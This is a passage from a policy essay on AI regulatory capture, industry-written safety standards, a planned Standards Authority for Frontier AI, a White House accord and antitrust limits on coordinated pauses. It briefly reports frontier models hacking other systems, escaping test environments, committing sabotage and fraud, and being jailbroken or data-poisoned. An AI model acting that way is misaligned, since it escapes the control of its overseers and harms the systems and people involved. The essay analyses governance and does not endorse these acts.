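Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, said companies like to fight over technical details because they know them better. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics. Joint research could unintentionally have the same effect, because it encourages officials to think of AI policy as a series of measurement problems.

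Most interviewees feared weak rules or no rules. This differs from the popular view of capture, in which large companies ask for strict rules that small ones can't afford. Only three interviewees discussed the use of policy to limit competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

The interviews also show how difficult the first part of the Carpenter–Moss test is. The experts named 14 goals when asked what AI regulation should achieve. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal did in more than seven. A policy that looks captured to someone who cares most about fairness may look sensible to someone who cares most about innovation.

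Most of the experts did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against claiming that it had. Their sample was small and not random, and they recorded which channels the experts considered important but did not measure the effects of any channel. They also finished their study before the American institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, so they could say little about the institutes.

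### Who brings evidence to regulators

When an American agency proposes a rule or asks for advice, anyone can send it a written comment. A well-funded industry could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) checked whether AI companies do this. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. After removing very short comments, near-duplicates and supplementary files, they had 2,664 left. They then used language models to extract and help classify the sources each comment cited.

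Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group of organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave some of the formal argument to the associations that represent them.

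Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, because the food industry had done so in public health consultations. They found no reliable difference between the groups. Of the 779 commenters, 38 organisations of several kinds, including 13 civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. When businesses cited their own research, however, 64% of the citations were to preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed), compared with 39% for universities.

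The results count against the idea that AI companies capture regulators through public comments alone. They are weaker evidence about capture in general, because citing many sources is different from being persuasive, and the study has no data on whether the comments changed any rule. The study also covers only the public record, while developers give their most valuable information, which is how their unreleased models behave, to CAISI or AISI in private.

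### Capture without regulatory power

In Dal Bó's narrow sense, nobody can capture AISI or CAISI, because they don't regulate anyone. Other definitions could apply to them. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes research that identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture", a term that covers public bodies as well as regulation. Wei and colleagues also describe indirect capture, in which an industry influences an intermediary, such as a university or an auditor, which then influences policymakers. An institute that advises ministers could be such an intermediary.

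It could do this in several ways. An institute helps to decide which risks count. If it always tests for cyberattack skills and never for discrimination, ministers will have measurements of one danger and only complaints about the other. Its tests may then become the reference for everyone else, since governments and companies tend to adopt methods that already exist. Araujo and colleagues describe standards as the institutes' more prescriptive function, because guidelines and protocols directly influence what companies do. (Standards bodies run by industry raise the same problem more directly.)

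Cooperation can also look like official approval. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* treats the 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that the government had agreed to coordinate regulation with industry and follow the lead of industry experts. That interpretation goes too far, because the agreements regulated nothing. But a company can still cite government testing when it argues that a law is unnecessary, whatever the tests found.

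Defenders of the institutes respond that they need close ties with developers to gain expertise. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, especially in a technical field. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that the relationship, though productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality. AISI could not have found weaknesses in OpenAI's prototypes without working closely with OpenAI.

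The institutes' staff have also contributed to findings that are unflattering to AI companies, such as the six-hour break through ChatGPT's safeguards, the data-poisoning result and the 2026 study of sabotage and fraud by frontier models. These findings are good evidence that the institutes do not only flatter the industry. They are weaker evidence of independence, because in each case a developer either helped with the research or had a chance to fix the fault. A report that an institute published over a company's objections would be stronger evidence.

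### Safety research as a substitute for law

An institute could do honest work and still help companies avoid regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) builds this argument on the legal scholar Tim Wu's description of computer code as a way to reduce the burden of law. Companies can design technology to avoid existing rules, as file-sharing networks tried to do with copyright, or they can try to change the rules, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies use safety techniques for both purposes. For instance, synthetic data may let a developer avoid rules on personal information, while evaluations help shape future law.

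AI companies' argument about evaluations is circular. They promise to adopt certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, and they present the tests as rigorous enough for this purpose. But they also say the science of testing is too young to support detailed laws. Governments and universities then work on improving the science, which makes the companies' promises more credible and reduces the pressure for legislation. In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar case to the federal government in 2023.

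On this view, the danger is that an institute shifts from making AI safe to persuading the public that voluntary measures are enough. Yew and Judge compare the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which had a reason to give good ratings to the banks that paid them. They want policymakers to ask what else the techniques do for the companies, but they don't claim that the techniques fail to protect anyone.

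The best reply is that an argument can be true even if it is convenient for the people making it. Testing was immature in 2024, as the British and American institutes' conflicting results on o1's cyberattack skills showed. A law that relied on either test would have rested on weak evidence. Amodei also objected only to premature and overly prescriptive laws, which leaves room for other laws. Yew and Judge don't show that any government would have passed a stricter law if the companies had done less safety research.

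Companies could make their position easier to judge by saying in advance when tests would be mature enough to be binding. For example, a developer could agree to support binding tests once two institutes, working separately, ranked the same ten models in nearly the same order. If the institutes did so and the developer still asked for more time, Yew and Judge's explanation would look much stronger.

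### Safety law as a barrier to competitors

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture because powerful organisations could use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. Complicated safety rules might keep small developers out of the market while costing large ones little. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, makes a similar point with the story of the bootleggers and the Baptists, in which Baptists campaign against legal alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers quietly support them because a ban is good for business. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

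There are cases of regulatory capture in other industries. Philip Morris lobbied for federal regulation of tobacco in the 2000s, and Wallach thinks it is easy to believe that the company wanted to keep out new competitors. In AI, however, the evidence points mostly the other way. AI Now notes that much of the technology industry fought SB 1047, although the bill required only basic documentation and review from the largest companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but still finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It also points out that other groups, such as lawyers, doctors and media companies, have reasons to influence AI rules.

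A congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does. Such a rule would cost the company nothing extra and require too little of it, while still burdening its competitors. Joint research makes this easier if the methods that leading companies develop with an institute later become legal requirements.

Because of the risk of capture, Dickinson (2026) proposes in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators pass fewer new technology laws and rely on courts to apply general rules about fraud, contracts and negligence, which no AI company wrote. This would protect against captured legislation, but courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm, which is too late for the catastrophic risks that the institutes study.

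### AISI's new name

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Fortune presented this as a retreat from safety in its headline, where it also mentioned that Britain had recruited Anthropic to improve its public services. Critics claimed the change suited the industry, because a security institute would give less attention to the everyday harms of products already on sale.

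The critics can meet the first part of the Carpenter–Moss test. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration said that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, and those terms can reasonably be read to include fairness.

The second part is only partly met. The government explicitly excluded bias, but AISI had never made it a priority. In October 2024, four months before the institute was renamed, Araujo and colleagues noted criticism that the institutes might be neglecting fairness and bias. The declaration's examples of frontier risks included cybersecurity and biotechnology, which stayed in the institute's remit. The Alignment Project and AISI's later sabotage tests show that it did not abandon safety in the wider sense.

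There is no public evidence for the third part. The agreement with Anthropic shows the company had good relations with ministers, not that Anthropic or anyone else in the industry asked for the change. Politics is at least as likely an explanation. Britain had elected a new government in July 2024, and the new American administration was hostile to talk of AI safety. Records of meetings in which companies asked for a narrower remit would change this assessment.

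The American renaming four months later fits the critics' description better. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. This was an open promise to favour the industry, but it also followed an election. In the Carpenter–Moss book, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer describe a similar pattern in mine safety, where inspectors are more lenient under Republican presidents. They call it "conditional forbearance" and treat it as pro-business government that voters chose. The renaming also did little to restrain CAISI, which was reviewing new models for the same administration less than a year later.

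### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators of models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

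In this case, the critics can appeal to an unusually clear public interest, preventing catastrophic harm, and can compare the draft with a stricter rival bill. They would still have to show that the rival bill serves that interest better. Licences could keep out incompetent evaluators, but they could also leave too few people to do the work. The court requirement is harder to defend on safety grounds, because evidence that a catastrophe is imminent may arrive too late to prevent it.

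Industry action is also beyond dispute, since Anthropic was promoting its own text. But the second part of the test is not met, because Congress has not adopted the bill and policy has not changed. Influence that produces no harmful policy is also not capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. Politico exposed an ordinary attempt at lobbying, and the company has already promised a revision because of the publicity.

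If Congress passed the bill and dropped the stricter one, the case for calling it capture would depend on the reason. Lawmakers might prefer Anthropic's version on its merits, or because they had no experts of their own to question it. A weak federal law could still be better than today's voluntary agreements, in which case it would be weak capture at most. But if it overrode a state's stronger law, people in that state could be worse off than with no federal law.

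## Safety standards written by the industry

AI companies can shape the rules by writing standards, which does not require a vote in Congress. A standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a model or reporting an accident. Following it is voluntary until a government, customer or insurer requires it, and by then its writers have settled most of the details. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body to write such standards for the most capable models, and six companies have promised the White House that they will adopt certain controls.

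### From a shared practice to a legal duty

Outside testing of unreleased models began as an experiment that two companies agreed to try, and it is now close to being a legal requirement. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to see whether the models could gather resources and copy themselves.

Security testing became a recommended practice in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) lists internal and external testing among them, with independent experts doing part of the work. The government then included the practice in the 2024 memoranda and the executive order of June 2026. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treated the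 order as a reversal by an administration that had resisted such measures. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the order was still voluntary.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe how they use outside assessors and how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". A practice that the leading developers agree on therefore gains some legal weight in California, although no legislator has voted on it. A large customer or an insurer could have a similar effect by refusing to deal with developers that don't follow the practice.

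None of these documents specifies a test result that would stop a release. Whoever writes the detailed standards will have to specify one or leave that decision to each company.

### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body on 14 July 2026. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), he wanted the United States to lead it and to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, instead of creating a new federal agency. The body would test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need excellent technical staff and a lot of computing power.

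The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing the idea before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had first wanted the government to take part. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia helped stall the order. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government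 did anything more.

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* revealed that the companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 describes the tasks they had in mind:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model goes into use
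- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- setting qualifications for independent auditors
- deciding which models are capable enough to need assessment.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. CAISI already tests models, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. That doubt is reasonable, given CAISI's budget of $10 million a year. But if companies pay for a better-equipped tester, the government may come to depend on that tester for information about the companies' models.

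Membership was also unsettled. The group did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights so that anyone can run and alter them. The authority could include them later if their models crossed its threshold. The founders would at first regulate mainly themselves, and they would help decide when their competitors had to join.

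According to 金融界, the companies approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz before advising the White House on AI until June 2026. The working group also discussed Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, for senior posts. It had not contacted everyone on its list.

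The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and advises CAISI. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and Barnes led its testing team in 2023, so few people know more about outside testing. But METR might want to qualify as an auditor under rules Barnes had helped write, and Christiano has a duty to one of the authority's founders. Both would have to stay out of some of the authority's most important decisions.

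The companies had still not said how the authority would enforce anything. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem. This person said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new body.

### What FINRA has that the authority lacks

FINRA, the model for the planned authority, is also funded by industry. It is a private non-profit that relies mainly on fees from the firms it oversees. The difference is that Congress gave the government a role in FINRA's work. Almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public must belong to FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment, must approve most of them and can change those already in force.

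FINRA can fine a firm or expel it, and expulsion usually ends the firm's business. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a public body must supervise a private one with that much power over its members.

The three AI companies would keep the industry funding and the expert staff but leave out the supervision. If the authority told a member to delay a model by two months, the member could resign and release the model anyway, unless a law or a large customer made membership compulsory. A broker given such an order would have to obey or appeal. If the authority treated a small developer unfairly, the developer's only public recourse would be to sue.

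Supervision lets outsiders see the rules before they take effect and challenge them afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee good results. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, and the SEC missed it too.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes instead that the government authorise and oversee several competing private bodies. A developer could choose to have one of them certify its safety practices, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. This protection would give developers a reason to take part, which the planned authority has yet to offer. Competition between the bodies would keep three large companies from controlling the only certifier. It would also tempt developers to look for the most lenient one, so the government would have to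 be willing to withdraw a body's authorisation.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after news of the authority came out, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies promised to stop models from hacking into other systems after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had done so or had escaped from test environments. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met Trump's AI task force. The table combines the original promises with the deadlines listed in *White House says AI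 labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Promise | Deadline | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | What the minimum is, and whether it is the same for every company |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 | The team's size and its power to stop a release |
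| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 | What counts as independent, when the audit must finish and whether anyone will publish it |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed | The companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What happens if the committee finds a serious fault and the company disagrees |

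Under the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company picks and hires its own auditor, and the government has no role in choosing or approving it. Public companies also hire the firms that audit their accounts. But an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to overlook problems, so after the Enron scandal Congress set up a separate board to inspect those firms. The planned authority could do a similar job by certifying AI auditors, though the audited companies would found it.

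The order of the deadlines is also a problem, because companies must hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due and possibly before the authority exists. An auditor starting in January could only check a company against rules the company was still writing. Two companies might both pass even if one had written itself much easier rules.

The administration has few ways to make the companies keep their word. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a mechanism to enforce it. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other". None of the four layers lets one company inspect another, and the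 closest they come is a promise to meet regularly and write standards.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also notes that the companies already took, or had already promised, some of these measures. The December dates are still an improvement, because anyone can ask in January whether xAI or Meta has hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't will find it hard to explain why. The task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It is at least asking for progress, but it has no published power to punish a company that misses a date.

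The accord could matter more if it becomes law. Its signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). If Congress codified the steps without adding definitions, whatever auditors and minimum controls each company chose would comply with the law.

### How a safety rule can raise rivals' costs

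In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Economists call the mechanism behind this complaint "raising rivals' costs". A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors sufficiently more.

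The duopoly model used earlier for research spillovers shows how much more. If the price is again a − bQ and the two firms' costs per unit are c₁ and c₂, the first firm produces

q₁ = (a − 2c₁ + c₂) / 3b

and earns b·q₁². Its profit therefore rises whenever the rule adds more than twice as much to the rival's unit cost as to its own. With a = 10, b = 1 and unit costs of 4, each firm earns 4. If a rule adds 0.5 to the leader's cost and 2 to the rival's, the leader's profit rises to 5.4 and the rival's falls to 0.7. The price rises from 6 to 6.8, so customers pay for the leader's gain.

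Many safety costs don't grow with sales, so they can be harder on small firms. Suppose an external audit, an internal monitoring team and paperwork cost $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion and 10% for one with sales of $100 million. Applying rules only above a threshold can protect small developers at first. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that a fixed threshold based on a model's characteristics will cover more small developers every year, because today's frontier model soon becomes ordinary. It suggests regulating companies instead of models.

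Unpublished rules also hurt small developers. The White House and leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed on the August framework for testing models, which has not been published. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), smaller labs were unhappy about this. Companies that took part in the discussions can begin to adapt their products months before other companies.

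The problem is worst for open-weight developers. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for dangerous requests and block them. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer usually can't see how they use it, and they can often remove its safeguards with little computing power. A standard that required monitoring would be moderately expensive for Anthropic or OpenAI to meet, but impossible for an open-weight developer.

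The standard could instead specify a result, such as a limit on how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon after a skilled attacker has spent a week trying to defeat its protections. A developer could meet the limit by monitoring users, removing dangerous material from the training data, or using another method. Some open-weight models might still fail because they were dangerous, but the standard would not fail a model because of how its developer distributed it.

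There is little evidence so far that the three companies want to shut out competitors. Their plan would not initially apply to Meta or most open-weight developers, and the authority has published no standards whose effects anyone could measure. The objection is a stronger argument for designing the process carefully than for suspecting the companies' motives.

### The case for a common floor

Defenders of common standards worry instead that careful companies will lose business to careless ones. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a penalty for carelessness worth more than one point would be enough to keep each company careful. A minimum safety standard can therefore help all the companies as well as the public, even though it costs the companies money.

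This argument works only if the floor applies to everyone who could undercut it. If the authority binds Google, OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta, xAI or developers in China, a careful member can still lose customers to a careless outsider. If it binds them too, it imposes costs on companies that had no part in writing the rules. The founders can't both answer the complaint about rivals' costs by pointing to the narrow first round and defend the authority as a common floor. A common floor requires wide coverage, which they can justify only by giving the newcomers a say.

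An industry standard also needs a penalty for companies that don't meet it. A voluntary body could publish the names of those companies, which might then lose customers. In a prisoner's dilemma, this would help only if the lost business outweighed the gain from skimping on safety.

The companies also argue that nobody else knows enough to write the standards. They train the models, see how millions of people misuse them and have most of the computing power needed for large tests. Standards written without them would probably contain requirements that don't work. But AISI and CAISI found flaws that OpenAI had missed in its own products, and open-weight developers know more than OpenAI does about what happens to a model after its release. Expertise is a good reason to include the three companies among those who write the standards, but not to give them a majority.

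### What a fair process would require

A 1995 US law tells federal agencies to use standards from private voluntary consensus bodies, where practical, instead of writing their own. Under the White House budget office's Circular A-119, such a body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow due process, offer a way to appeal, and decide by consensus. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, after the group has fairly considered objections. Due process includes answering objections, which works best if the body publishes its reasons.

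| Criterion | FINRA | The planned authority, as of late September 2026 | The White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | The SEC publishes proposed rules for comment | Three companies design it; membership undecided | Text public; only signatories have agreed to meet on standards |
| Balance | Public members outnumber industry members on the board | Former officials and a testing expert considered for posts; no seats announced for users or small developers | Six companies and the president |
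| Consensus | The board votes and the SEC approves | Agreement needed among the founders | Signatories agree among themselves |
| Appeal | To the SEC, then to a federal court | None announced | None |
| Published reasons | The SEC explains its approvals | None announced | None required |

The criteria only work together. Three companies can easily reach a consensus if they are the only ones present, and an open meeting does little for a small developer if the founders can always outvote it. FINRA isn't a consensus body, but it makes up for this with public members and SEC supervision, neither of which the authority has announced.

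The authority could meet most of the criteria without waiting for Congress. It could publish draft standards for 60 days, reply in writing to serious objections, and divide its votes equally among large developers, other developers and people outside the industry. An independent panel could hear appeals. Security is a legitimate reason to keep some test questions secret, but not the pass mark or the method for deciding who must take the test. A published question about nerve agents could help an attacker, and would also let developers train for the test.

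Such a process would be slower, and a standard that takes two years to write would be useless for models that companies replace every few months. This is the best practical argument for letting a small group start. The authority could issue temporary standards that expire after a set period, such as a year, unless a broader group confirms them. Competition law also gives the companies a reason to follow an open procedure.

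### When self-regulation has worked: nuclear power

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is the most encouraging precedent for the authority. American nuclear companies founded it in December 1979, nine months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Its teams, which include experts from other plants, examine each nuclear plant about every two years. They grade the plant and report to its chief executive, who has to face the other chief executives when the institute shares the grades.

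American plants had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the following two decades. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules in that period, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement came from the institute.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how the institute and the commission depended on each other. The institute criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the company's board to change its management, and the president and chairman left in 1988. The institute's private criticism had not been enough until the commission's action made it expensive for the company to ignore.

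Other conditions helped. An accident at one plant could lead the government to close them all, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Most of the companies were local monopolies in the institute's early years, so they lost no customers by teaching one another to run plants better. The industry's mutual insurer considered the institute's grades when setting premiums, so a bad grade cost money even if the regulator did nothing.

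The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began without comparable sanctions. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that its members did not cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies, and may have cut it more slowly. Companies with poor records could join for appearances and change little.

AI developers have some stake in each other's safety, since a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring strict rules for all. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 already had part of this effect by helping to produce the accord and the plan for an authority. But AI companies compete fiercely for the same customers, so they have more to lose than the nuclear companies did by revealing their weaknesses to each other. They also have no federal regulator that can shut down a model the way the commission shut down the Peach Bottom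 nuclear plant.

The nuclear institute keeps its grades confidential, which probably makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes. The public can accept the secrecy because the commission has its own inspectors at every plant and publishes what they find. An AI authority could reasonably ask for the same confidentiality once a public body had a similar right to inspect its members. Until then, outsiders would have to rely mostly on the findings the authority published.

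## When cooperation between rivals breaks competition law

A standards body that told its members to hold back a model might expose them to lawsuits. American antitrust law bans many agreements between rivals and makes no general exception for agreements that improve safety. Companies can probably test each other's models and share safety research without breaking the law. Agreeing to slow down is much riskier. In September 2026, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to do so.

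### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Anyone who sues under it must first show there was an agreement. If OpenAI delays a model because it failed a safety test, and Google notices and delays its own, neither has broken Section 1, because each decided alone. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court refused to treat similar behaviour by rivals as proof of a conspiracy. But an understanding between two competitors counts as an agreement even if nothing is signed, and in a criminal case prosecutors don't have to show that anyone carried it out.

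If there was an agreement, the court applies one of two tests. The per se rule makes an agreement illegal whatever the companies' reasons for it, and normally applies to agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Under the rule of reason, which applies to most other agreements, the court weighs the benefits to competition against the harms.

Courts treat agreements to limit output harshly because they can raise profits even when they serve no other purpose. In the earlier example of rivals' costs, two firms face a price of 10 − Q and unit costs of 4. When they compete, each sells 2 units at a price of 6 and earns a profit of 4. If they agree to sell 1.5 units each, the price rises to 7 and each earns 4.5. A court therefore can't treat companies' willingness to hold back as a sign of good intentions.

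The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the law, but only the department can bring criminal cases. State attorneys general can also sue, as can private parties, who bring most of the cases. A private plaintiff who wins normally receives three times the loss, so companies have to worry about lawsuits from customers even when the government supports them.

### Which safety work is risky

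Felstead thinks that testing a rival's models, sharing incident reports and building models together are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that most of these projects would probably survive the rule of reason. The table applies that analysis to the main forms of cooperation. The risk ratings are rough, since no court has ruled on any of them as AI safety measures.

| Form of cooperation | Main legal worry | Likely test | Risk |
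|---|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's released models | Little, since customers can use the same models | Rule of reason | Low |
| Sharing safety research and incident reports | Partners may do less research than they would as rivals | Rule of reason | Low |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | The tester can guess the rival's plans | Rule of reason | Moderate |
| Exchanging release dates or pricing plans | Each company can relax when it knows the other's plans | Rule of reason, unless it supports a hidden agreement on output or prices | High |
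| Agreeing to delay or limit models | Customers get fewer or weaker products | Probably per se | Very high |
| Agreeing on a minimum price for safer models | Customers pay more | Per se | Very high |

Two developers could have a respectable reason to agree on a minimum price, as in the last row, such as making sure that both can afford safety research, but it would still be price fixing. Splitting the market would be just as legally risky, for example if one company took business customers and the other took consumers so that neither duplicated the other's safety work.

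The 1988 spillover model helps explain why joint research gets a more lenient test. In that model, cooperation can increase or reduce research, depending on the spillovers, so a court has to look at the particular project.

Sharing release plans is more legally risky. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of an AI race, companies find it easier to hold back when they can see each other's progress, but this visibility can raise antitrust concerns. A company that knows its rival won't launch before March has less reason to hurry in January, which is good for safety testing but may be bad for customers. The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026 for a second round of tests avoided most of this problem because they covered only models already on sale.

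Working through a government institute also avoids most of this problem, because CAISI can warn two companies about a weakness they share without telling either when the other plans to launch. An ordinary testing agreement between a company and an institute is not an agreement between competitors, and would become one only if the companies used the institute to pass each other commercial plans or promises.

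### Four ways to pause

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and on similar models, and would publish no related research. Other developers would hear about the failure and do the same. They would all resume once they had studied the danger, taken precautions and met agreed safety thresholds.

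The plan has four versions, and Felstead's analysis shows how much their legal risk depends on who promises what to whom.

In the first version, the public presses companies to pause, and each company decides for itself without promising anything. This is almost certainly legal because there is no agreement, but it is also the least likely to work. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company that holds back alone does worse than one that races. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

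In the second version, the developers sign a contract to pay an outside tester, tell each other about failures and pause when any of them finds a dangerous ability. The contract would probably fail in court because competitors would be promising each other not to develop and sell products. That looks like an ordinary output limit and could fall under the per se rule.

The companies would have two arguments for the rule of reason, both from a 1984 case about televised college football, *NCAA v. Board of Regents*. The Supreme Court said that judges may avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when the product couldn't exist without some agreement between competitors. Football teams, for instance, have to agree on the number of players. AI companies can sell chatbots without agreeing on anything, so the second argument is weak. The first is stronger,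 because no court has ruled on a pause that depends on the results of a safety test.

Even if the companies win the argument about the test, a court might still strike down their contract. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, allows that judges might be more lenient toward a monitored pause in AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought the product. A pause triggered by a specific test result is also much narrower than a permanent ban on bidding. But a company that relied on that distinction would risk years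 of litigation.

The third version replaces the contract between developers with separate contracts between each developer and a common auditor. If the auditor finds that one company's model is dangerous, it tells the others to pause too. The legal risk is somewhat lower, especially if the auditor is independent and applies objective rules that leave it no discretion. But Google would still have to stop work if Anthropic's model failed, so a court could see the separate contracts as a single agreement between competitors, with the auditor as go-between.

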